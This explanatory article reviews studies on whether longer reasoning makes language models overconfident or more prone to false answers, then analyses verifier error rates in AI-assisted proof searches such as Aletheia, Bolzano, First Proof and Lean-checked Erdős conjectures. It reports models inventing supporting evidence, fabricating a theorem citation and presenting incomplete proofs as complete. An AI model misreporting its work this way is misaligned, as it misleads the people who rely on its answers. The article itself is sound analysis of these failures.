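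Many factual questions require both deduction and **recall**, the retrieval of facts stored during training. One question in the study asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro only worked out the new birth year and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in July 1968, recalled who was in office then, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The extra thinking let the model combine facts it already had. Further attempts at recall can also help when a model has stored a fact but doesn't retrieve it reliably at first.

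Fresh observation, such as searching the web or running a program, brings in information from outside the model. The limit is then the combined information in the model and the outside source. A model that never learned a birthday can look it up, though it must still judge whether the source is reliable.

The error to avoid is treating one of these as another. In one example from the study, gpt-oss-20b had to name the year in which a computer scientist received an award. After trying several years, it wrote that he was "maybe" recognized in 2005. It then seemed to recall a sentence giving that year, imagined that his CV might list it, and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. Once "2005" is in the text, the model is likely to write it again whether or not it is true, so a restatement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move the odds. If the model counts each restatement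 as doubling the odds, five of them turn even odds into 32 to 1. The odds grow faster than with the worthless checks in the table because half of those checks pointed the other way.

Gemini 2.5 Flash went further and treated its own recall as new evidence. It was asked, without access to outside sources, how large a bond Jeffrey Epstein had posted at a Florida jail in 2006. The summary of its thinking describes a "mental simulation" of a search in which CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all confirmed $2 million. The correct figure was $3,000. The model had generated all three confirmations itself, so their agreement was not the strong evidence that three independent sources would have provided.

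## Does confidence outrun accuracy as chains of thought lengthen?

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what a model can learn by questioning itself, but their proof doesn't establish what the model does at that limit. Extra thinking might help it recognize that it lacks the answer, or lead it to accept a guess. They found examples of both in experiments with 14 reasoning models.

### More answers, but few more right ones

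Zhao and colleagues tested models on 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions each require several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The models had no access to outside sources. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

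More thinking rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on either test. The clear exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 18 and 28 percentage points on FRAMES as their budgets grew. Their smallest budget, 256 tokens, often cut off the reasoning before it was complete.

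Wrong answers changed much more. From low to high effort, the false-claim rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Grok-3 mini improved on both tests. Their SimpleQA rates fell by over 12 points and by 4 points, respectively.

These changes came mostly from the models answering more or less often. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's errors rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined, so at least 24% of all the questions must have gone from "I don't know" to a wrong answer. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an error by thinking longer, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

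GPT-5 didn't gain enough right answers to justify its higher false-claim rate. At low effort, it got 41% of the SimpleQA questions right and 15% wrong, so 26% of the answers it gave were wrong. To keep that share at 26% after wrong answers rose by nine points, it would have needed to get about 66% of the questions right. The study found no gain that large on SimpleQA among models that were already thinking.

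The first few hundred tokens of thinking had a very different effect. Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with thinking turned off, or nearly off in the case of the two GPT-5 models, and with thinking at a low setting. These are four of the results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Declined | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
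| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 tokens | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 tokens | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural length | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |

Across both tests, the false share fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA, and its instructions also differed between the two modes. The choice of measure matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its false-claim rate rose by 19 points, but its false share fell slightly because it also gave many more right answers.

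Searching in parallel had the opposite effect from thinking longer. The researchers drew 15 answers per question from each of five models and took a majority vote. The false-claim rate fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions. A likely reason is that a model that doesn't know an answer guesses differently each time, so "I don't know" can get the most votes. Within a single long chain of thought, the model can instead keep returning to one guess.

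### Building on an early guess

The question about the computer scientist's award shows how a model can go from declining to answering. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined. At high effort, it settled on 2005 and supported that guess with the imagined CV and an invented list of that year's winners that included the scientist. It went from writing "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

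To see how common this was, they found where the final wrong answer first appeared in each of gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort, 30% at medium and 17% at high. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model thinks longer, but these are percentages of chains that differ greatly in length. If a high-effort chain is eight times as long as a low-effort one, 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the shorter chain. The wrong answer therefore probably appeared after more tokens at high effort, and the model then spent most of its thinking without settling on a different answer.

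That is consistent with confirmation bias, but the analysis covered only wrong answers. Right answers may also come up early and then reappear many times as the model checks them. The analysis would also need to test whether invented support follows wrong guesses more often than genuine support follows right ones.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) model the effect of an early guess with simple mathematics and call it hypothesis lock-in. Because the reasoner's first guess is already in the text, each later step is more likely to support it. The reasoner's stated confidence depends on how consistent the text looks. Since the guess never changes, accuracy stays the same while confidence rises. If the first guess is right 60% of the time and confidence climbs from 60% to 95%, overconfidence grows from zero to 35 percentage points.

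The researchers tested this with 47 trick questions in 21 categories, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" together imply that all C are A. They asked each question three times at each of four levels of reasoning, set by written instructions rather than token limits. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, was the only model they tested at every level. Its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its overconfidence.

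| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% |

Going from no reasoning to heavy reasoning halved the overconfidence. Confidence rose, but it started at 95% and had little room to grow, while accuracy rose by 28 points. A gain that large also means the model often abandoned its first guess, which the lock-in model rules out. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the theory, with slightly higher confidence and lower accuracy.

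Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on expected calibration error, which they report as 0.044 without reasoning and 0.104 with light reasoning. These figures can't be right. Positive and negative gaps don't cancel in calibration error, so it can't be smaller than the overall overconfidence, which was 0.493 without reasoning. The sample was also weak, since only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and they warn that the model may have been more likely to give a usable confidence figure when it was sure. They ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. The lock-in model is still a reasonable guess about what happens in cases like the 2005 example, but this experiment doesn't support it.

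### When the model must state its confidence

The best way to test whether longer reasoning makes a model more confident in wrong answers is to have it answer the same questions at several effort levels and state its confidence each time. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, using three effort levels, five question-answering tests and a confidence scale from 0 to 100.

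The effect depended on whether the extra thinking improved accuracy. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, accuracy averaged over the two models rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose much more.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error is the average stated confidence. This average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their wrong answers.

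A perfectly calibrated model could also produce this result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence in each and gets 60 right. After thinking longer, it corrects 30 of its 40 errors and gives every answer 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence on the 10 questions it got wrong both times has risen from 60% to 90%. Looking only at persistent errors leaves out the corrections that justify the higher confidence.

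The SimpleQA result is harder to explain this way, because the model corrected few errors there. Mei and colleagues also found that, with all the tests combined, more effort moved more answers into the 85–100% confidence range, but accuracy fell in parts of that range, such as 90–95%. If the model were calibrated, answers given 90–95% confidence would stay about 90–95% accurate however many there were. So false confidence probably grew somewhat, although the 7-point figure may be too high.

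Whether reviewing the reasoning improved calibration depended on the instructions and the model. The researchers gave each chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model, which assessed the answer without changing it. A neutral request to reconsider slightly raised calibration error on average. Asking the copy to find flaws lowered the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave nearly twice as many of its answers a confidence of 90–95% after the review.

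### Guessing how confident scientists are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) measures overconfidence on a different kind of task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, labels many of its statements with its scientists' confidence, from "low" to "very high". The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to supply them. They scored the four labels from 0 to 3 and called a model overconfident if its average score was higher than the scientists' average.

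By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. The researchers also asked it to reproduce expert classifications of the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer. On this task, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

The model was not judging its own answers in either task. If it labels a statement "high" when the scientists chose "medium", it has overestimated how sure the scientists are, but it might still be very unsure about the label. The researchers didn't ask how sure it was. The result shows that thinking biased the model's answers in one direction, but it doesn't show that the model became too sure of them. The bias is still a problem for someone who uses a model to find out how settled a scientific question is.

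Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a modest thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early gain could be chance, though the later drop is less likely to be. On the cancer classifications, even a little thinking lowered accuracy, from 66.9% to 62.4%.

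Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to information matters more than reasoning. That fits the distinction between recall and fresh observation, but the gain may be inflated. The IPCC prints its confidence labels beside the statements, so the model could have looked up the answers.

### When longer thinking makes the answers worse

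If accuracy falls with longer thinking, overconfidence grows unless confidence falls too. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce such declines. In one task, a model predicted a real student's grade from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time was by far the most useful clue, and its correlation with the actual grades was 0.73.

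When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without thinking, it relied mainly on study time. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which had little to do with the grades, so its errors grew. The model had no data on other students in this version of the task, so it was replacing a sensible assumption with worse ones rather than finding chance patterns in data, as can happen when testing many vitamins. The two problems look similar because a longer chain of thought also considers more possible explanations, some of which sound plausible.

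Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with larger budgets, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several models showed no clear trend. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely solved the problem, because the models could compare the new student with similar ones.

Irrelevant information caused errors in even simpler tasks. The researchers told models that they had an apple and an orange, added either several sentences about probabilities or some computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking. With long thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the sentences about probabilities and to about 80% with the code. It often reached the simple answer in its chain of thought and then went back to the distraction.

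Gema and colleagues also compared answers by natural length, sampling five per question and ranking them from shortest to longest. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, but it showed no such decline when the researchers set its budget. Natural length is a less reliable guide to the effect of longer thinking, because a model may think for longer when it is already struggling with the question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought.

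In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to control how long models thought. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. *Thinking Past the Answer*, a 2026 study of newer reasoning models, distinguishes such harmful overthinking from wordiness that leaves the answer unchanged.

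To find out why accuracy fell, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers from the smallest model after each forced continuation. The answers varied more as the thinking grew longer, and the variation rose steeply around the point where accuracy declined. This is the opposite of lock-in, in which a longer chain of thought should make the model repeat the same answer more often.

They explain both the rise and the fall in accuracy by this growing variety. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line, spread around a centre that may be some distance from the right answer. Credit for an answer falls off with its distance from the right one, in a bell curve. If the centre is a distance D away, the average credit is highest when

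(spread of the answers)² + (width of the credit curve)² = D².

Suppose the answers are centred at a distance D = 3 from the right one, and the credit curve has a width of 1. More spread then raises the average credit until the spread reaches about 2.8, because more answers land near the right one, and lowers it after that. If the answers are already centred on the right one, any extra spread lowers the average credit.

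They conclude that the early gains are an illusion caused by randomness. This is doubtful for a model that already gets 82% of its answers right. On most questions its answers already centre on the correct one, so more randomness should have lowered accuracy immediately. The early gains probably include real corrections. Randomness better explains the later decline, when the model had finished its work and the software kept telling it to reconsider.

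Neither study asked the models for their confidence. Podolak and Verma suggest that a model's confidence reflects the variety of answers it considers. If so, the extra variety could make the model less confident as it becomes less accurate. It would then be wrong more often but not necessarily more overconfident.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in what they compared and in what they counted as an error.

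| Study | Task | Comparison | Free to decline? | Measure | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Facts and multiple-choice questions | Reasoning models with ordinary ones | No | Calibration | Better |
| Yoon and colleagues | Facts | Normal length with forced extra thinking | No | Calibration | No reliable change |
| Zhao and colleagues | Facts | Little or no thinking with a low setting | Yes | False share | Lower in 11 of 12 cases |
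| Zhao and colleagues | Facts | Less thinking with more | Yes | False-claim rate | Higher for several models, lower for two |
| Mei and colleagues | Graduate-level science | Low effort with high | No | Calibration | Better |
| Mei and colleagues | Hard facts (SimpleQA) | Low effort with high | No | Calibration | Worse |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | No reasoning with heavy reasoning | No | Overconfidence | Halved |
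| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' confidence labels | No thinking with a few hundred tokens | Not measured | Average label compared with the experts' | Too high by more |
| Gema and colleagues | Predicting grades | Small budgets with large | No | Size of the error | Larger for some models |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Mathematics | Normal length with forced extra thinking | No | Accuracy | Higher, then lower |

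Most of the good results come from comparing thinking with little or no thinking, while most of the bad ones come from extending thinking that had already begun, on questions where more of it couldn't add much. The GPQA result fits this pattern, since extra effort still solved more problems and calibration improved. The main exception is Lacombe and colleagues' figures, which got worse within the first few hundred tokens, but their task didn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

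The largest increases in false claims came from models that answered questions they had previously declined. This change can have at least three causes. A small budget may cut the reasoning off before the model reaches an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the question about Epstein's bond for this reason when it had 256 tokens, and gave a wrong answer when it had 512. A model may also start guessing more often without becoming more confident. Or it may become confident in a false answer, as gpt-oss-20b seems to have done with 2005.

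The model was told to answer only when sure, so if it answers after more thinking, it may have become surer or may have relaxed its standard. A count of wrong answers can't distinguish between these two explanations, and some of the extra willingness to answer may reflect growing false belief.

Stated confidence on a fixed set of questions is better evidence, and it changed much less. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, confidence in persistent errors rose by 2 and 7 points, and part of that rise could occur in a calibrated model, while gpt-oss-20b's false-claim rate rose by 25 points. The models and questions differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that extra thinking can greatly increase the number of false claims with only a modest change in average confidence. A small rise in confidence is enough to do this if many questions are close to the point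 at which a model decides to answer.

### What newer models do

The evidence that more thinking increases false claims or false confidence comes mainly from models released in 2025 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments between June and November 2025, and both models that Mei and colleagues tested at different effort levels date from early that year. Tests from 2026 mostly show smaller effects.

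One of them, *PhantomBench* (2026), tests how models respond to questions about things that don't exist. It again used gpt-oss-20b, which made false claims at a lower rate at medium effort than at low effort, and a larger budget didn't raise the rate. This seems to contradict the 25-point rise on SimpleQA, but the model often hit the token limit at medium and high effort, which may have kept it from giving some wrong answers. The study also doesn't show that reasoning is harmless, because reasoning models made more false claims overall than non-reasoning ones. That difference may come from how the models were trained.

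*HalluWorld* (2026) tested newer models on simulated worlds in which the researchers know every fact. GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every effort level, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate rose slightly, from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort. Its error rate on questions about cause and effect rose more, from 19.7% to 27.1%, and most of that increase came between no thinking and low effort.

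More thinking did little to help newer models decline to act or answer when they should. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the effort. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings, adding reasoning made the smallest models slightly better at declining to answer and the larger ones worse.

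These results agree with the Artificial Analysis figures for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which gave no more wrong answers at maximum effort than at the settings just below it. Longer thinking therefore doesn't seem to cause a steep rise in false claims in general. But all these tests count errors or abstentions, so they can't confirm or refute the smaller rise in stated confidence that Mei and colleagues measured. For example, they wouldn't detect the growing overconfidence of a model whose error rate stayed at 5% while its average confidence rose from 95% to 99%.

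## What happens when few of the questions can be answered

The tests in the last section mostly use questions with known answers. Open mathematics problems are a harder test of self-checked search, because a model may be able to solve only a few in every hundred and nobody knows in advance which ones. Wrong proofs then have far more chances to pass the check than right ones.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

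The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a huge number of questions, and Thomas Bloom's website lists over a thousand of them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site still marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its verifier, also a language model, passed 212 answers.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians graded those answers. They marked 12 as ambiguous. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new, though three settled only part of a problem. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields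 and worked quickly, so a few of the verdicts may be wrong.

These figures give a rough false acceptance rate. The verifier rejected 488 answers, which nobody graded. If all of those were wrong, the search produced 625 wrong answers and the verifier accepted 137 of them, or 22%. If 50 of the rejected answers were right, the rate would rise only to 24%.

The 22% applies to the whole search on a problem, including any revisions, rather than to a single check. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers would reach about the same rate after five independent tries.

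The verifier was useful. About 9% of all gradable answers were technically correct, compared with 32% of those that passed the verifier. But more than two-thirds of the answers that passed were still wrong.

### The same check at different base rates

Suppose a system tries 1,000 problems, and a verifier passes every right answer and 22% of wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are wrong then depends on how many of the problems the system can solve.

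| Problems it can solve | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 110 | 18% |
| 200 | 200 | 176 | 47% |
| 92 (Aletheia's rate) | 92 | 200 | 68% |
| 20 | 20 | 216 | 92% |
| 5 | 5 | 219 | 98% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrong answers only doubles. The share of answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 98% mainly because the right answers nearly disappear.

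A label of "82% confident" would be accurate in the top row but about 50 percentage points too high on Aletheia's problems. To reduce the share of wrong answers among those that pass to 10% on those problems, the verifier could pass only about 1.1% of wrong answers. If the system could solve only 20 problems in 1,000, that limit would be about 0.2%.

### Thousands of problems and a shared set of notes

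*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search on a larger scale. Language models extracted about 3,800 open problems from research papers, and the Bolzano system worked on each one in rounds. In each round, one model call tried to make progress. Another call then criticized its work and updated the shared notes and draft proofs, from which the next round began.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Rounds | Flagged as promising | Judged solved |
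|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints | 1,600 | 4 | 250 | about 90 |
| STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference | 420 | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier computer science conferences | 900 | 2 | 57 | about 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 2 | 137 | about 80 |
| Total | 3,800 | | 485 | about 214 |

Only the four STOC solutions have been confirmed. The researchers checked them carefully and the original papers' authors verified them, though they reviewed only the main idea of two. The count of 210 for the others is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments. Zámečník and colleagues consider it reasonable given what authors have told them. But in the experiment by Rao and colleagues, model judges rejected far fewer solutions than human graders did, so such estimates may be too high.

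If we leave out STOC, where the last column counts only confirmed solutions, Bolzano flagged 444 outputs as promising, and about 210 of them were solutions. The other 234 came from about 3,170 problems without an accepted solution, a false acceptance rate of about 7%. The comparable figure for Aletheia is 28%, counting answers to the wrong question as errors. Bolzano's screening was much stricter, but about half of the flagged outputs still failed because the system solved only about 6% of the problems. The researchers did not systematically review the unflagged outputs, so some solutions may remain among them.

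The shared notes add a risk that independent attempts don't have. Zámečník and colleagues warn that if the verifier accepts a false lemma (an intermediate result), the lemma can spread through the notes, and later agents "may repeat it with increasing confidence". Building on a lemma in later rounds doesn't confirm it. Treating those rounds as confirmation is the same mistake gpt-oss-20b made when it treated its own restatements of "2005" as evidence, except that here the restatements come from several agents. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. More rounds also give the verifier more chances to find and remove a bad lemma, so a longer search could either raise or lower the overall risk.

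It's hard to tell from the table whether that effect occurred, because the runs with two rounds also used a newer model and different papers. About 36% of the promising outputs from recent preprints were judged solved after four rounds, compared with 62% for the two collections that had two rounds, but this difference may have nothing to do with the number of rounds.

### Proofs in front of referees

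First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The organizers posted the first batch of ten problems in February 2026, let anyone try them for a week and did not grade the results. OpenAI released ten attempts by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company initially believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct.

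OpenAI's staff held the mistaken belief, and they had also chosen the best of a few attempts for some problems. A researcher there said the company was training the model to think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". That would be an improvement only if the model also lost confidence in incorrect proofs.

Errors of this kind can be hard for a model to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses an invalid proof that Aletheia wrote for problem 7 of the same batch. GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting the hidden error precisely, and an unguided checker could easily object instead to an assumption that specialists accept.

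The second batch, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, was a controlled test. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems themselves, with no human help during the runs, and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each anonymous submission and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An error counted as minor only if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Poor writing or citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

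Of the 39 submissions, 5 were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions, which counted as passing. Another 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

| System | Cost | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, mainly using GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 6 | 3 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness, using GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | $117 | 5 | 5 |
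| Princeton Momus, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | 1 | 9 |

Technical faults made ProofCouncil fail one problem and disrupted several of Momus's calls. The UCLA system spent 41 times as much as the single prompts to the same base model, yet it passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil spent less than the UCLA system and passed two problems that the single prompts had failed. How a system uses extra computation evidently matters a good deal.

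At least four of the 22 unsuccessful submissions were openly partial, so not every failure was a false claim. Others presented incomplete proofs as complete. On a geometry problem that no system solved, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved" and so didn't allow it to stop and report that it had found no proof.

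For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers began deducting marks for wrong answers to give systems a reason to decline to answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra, used directly, got seven. Every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

One system did decline often. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted answers to only five of the ten problems and got three right. It gave two wrong answers, compared with three for GPT-6 Astra, but they made up 40% of its submissions, compared with 30% for Astra. Declining lowered the number of errors without making the remaining answers more reliable, although five submissions are too few to judge a system by.

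Unlike the Erdős and Bolzano projects, First Proof uses only problems with a short proof that the contributor already knows. Each of the ten problems in its third batch was solved by at least one system. The share of false answers on First Proof is therefore probably lower than it would be on a list of open problems.

### When a program checks the proof

A proof checker verifies a proof without relying on judgement. In Lean, the most widely used checker in these projects, the statement and the proof are both written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so persuasive writing and invented citations have no effect.

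*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model succeeded if it proved the conjecture or its negation, and it could work until it had spent $300 or 72 hours.

The researchers also had to prevent cheating. A program called Comparator compiled each submission in isolation and checked that its statement, and every definition the statement used, were identical to the trusted copy. It allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out proofs that assume their own conclusion. It then ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

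GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Astra's other 66 runs reached the spending limit without a verified proof. None of the proofs that Lean accepted were false. If the verifier had instead passed false proofs at Aletheia's 22% rate, it would have accepted about 15 from those 66 runs along with the two correct ones, and 88% of the accepted proofs would have been false.

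Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts, some with larger budgets, and Astra settled three more of the conjectures. One was Erdős's first problem, from 1931, and one of its two disproofs took 84 hours. That disproof is as trustworthy as a five-hour disproof of another conjecture, because the kernel checked both in the same way. Astra failed to settle another 56 conjectures in a total of 172 attempts. At a 22% rate, about 38 of those attempts would have ended in a false proof.

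The checker is reliable, but it also rejects correct mathematics that the model can't express in Lean. If an argument depends on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, the model must prove those results too. Astra may therefore have had some correct ideas about the conjectures in its 66 unsuccessful runs.

Formal checking also helps people find their errors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how its author took a reviewer's advice to formalize a proof before submitting it anywhere, spent months doing so with AI coding agents, and found exactly where the argument failed.

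The largest example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026 and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. That is too much for any team of referees to read, but within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the proof and its formal statement.

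### A correct proof of the wrong statement

They had to certify the statement separately because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a Lean translation can compile, and even be provable, while changing the meaning of the original.

Two cases from 2026 show the problem. In September, OpenAI released a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. In an earlier project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an agent disproved an Erdős conjecture under one definition of a set's "density" and proved it under another.

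Search makes this risk worse because misstated problems are often easier than the intended ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy, and the model proves all of those but only 2% of the other 950. Of its 69 correct proofs, 50 (72%) would be proofs of the wrong statement. Similarly, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers (79%) addressed an unintended question. Most of those came from ambiguous terms or notation, and some came from errors in the problem text. In one case, Erdős himself had misstated the problem, and Bloom's site had copied it accurately. Feng and colleagues note that formal checking would not have helped with any of these cases.

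In the example with 1,000 statements, a longer search would lower the share of misdirected proofs. The model solves the easy, misstated problems early, so extra effort goes mostly to the real ones. If it eventually proves 5% of the real problems, the share of misdirected proofs falls from 72% to 51%.

Someone who understands the subject must therefore compare the formal statement with the original, which usually takes much less work than checking the proof. Bloom made this comparison for the 18 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős that an automated system had translated. The comparison is easiest when the statement is short and uses definitions that many people have already examined. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the example of an October 2026 result that is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition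 of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

OpenAI published that result in a release covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Of the published results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

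Even if all 372 had been wrong, OpenAI's screening would have passed wrong answers on only about 9% of the problems, so it was clearly stricter than Aletheia's. But with this many problems, even a check that passed only 1% of wrong answers would add about 36 false results from the problems the model couldn't solve. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so readers can't see how much the model searched before reaching the rest.

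### The verifier and the length of the search

FrontierMath Erdős allowed longer and more expensive searches than many of those in First Proof, and it produced no false proofs. A longer search can lead to more false claims only if the verifier can make mistakes. If it can, the number of false claims depends on both the length of the search and the quality of the verifier. Suppose a system can solve 2% of its problems, always on the first attempt, and the verifier accepts every right answer. On the other 98%, each attempt produces an independent wrong answer.

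| False acceptance rate per attempt | False share with 1 attempt | False share with up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 49% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most answers the poorest verifier accepts are wrong, even without repeated search. The length of the search matters a great deal with the verifier that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. Unlike improving the verifier, shortening the search can also miss right answers, since real systems often need several attempts to find one.

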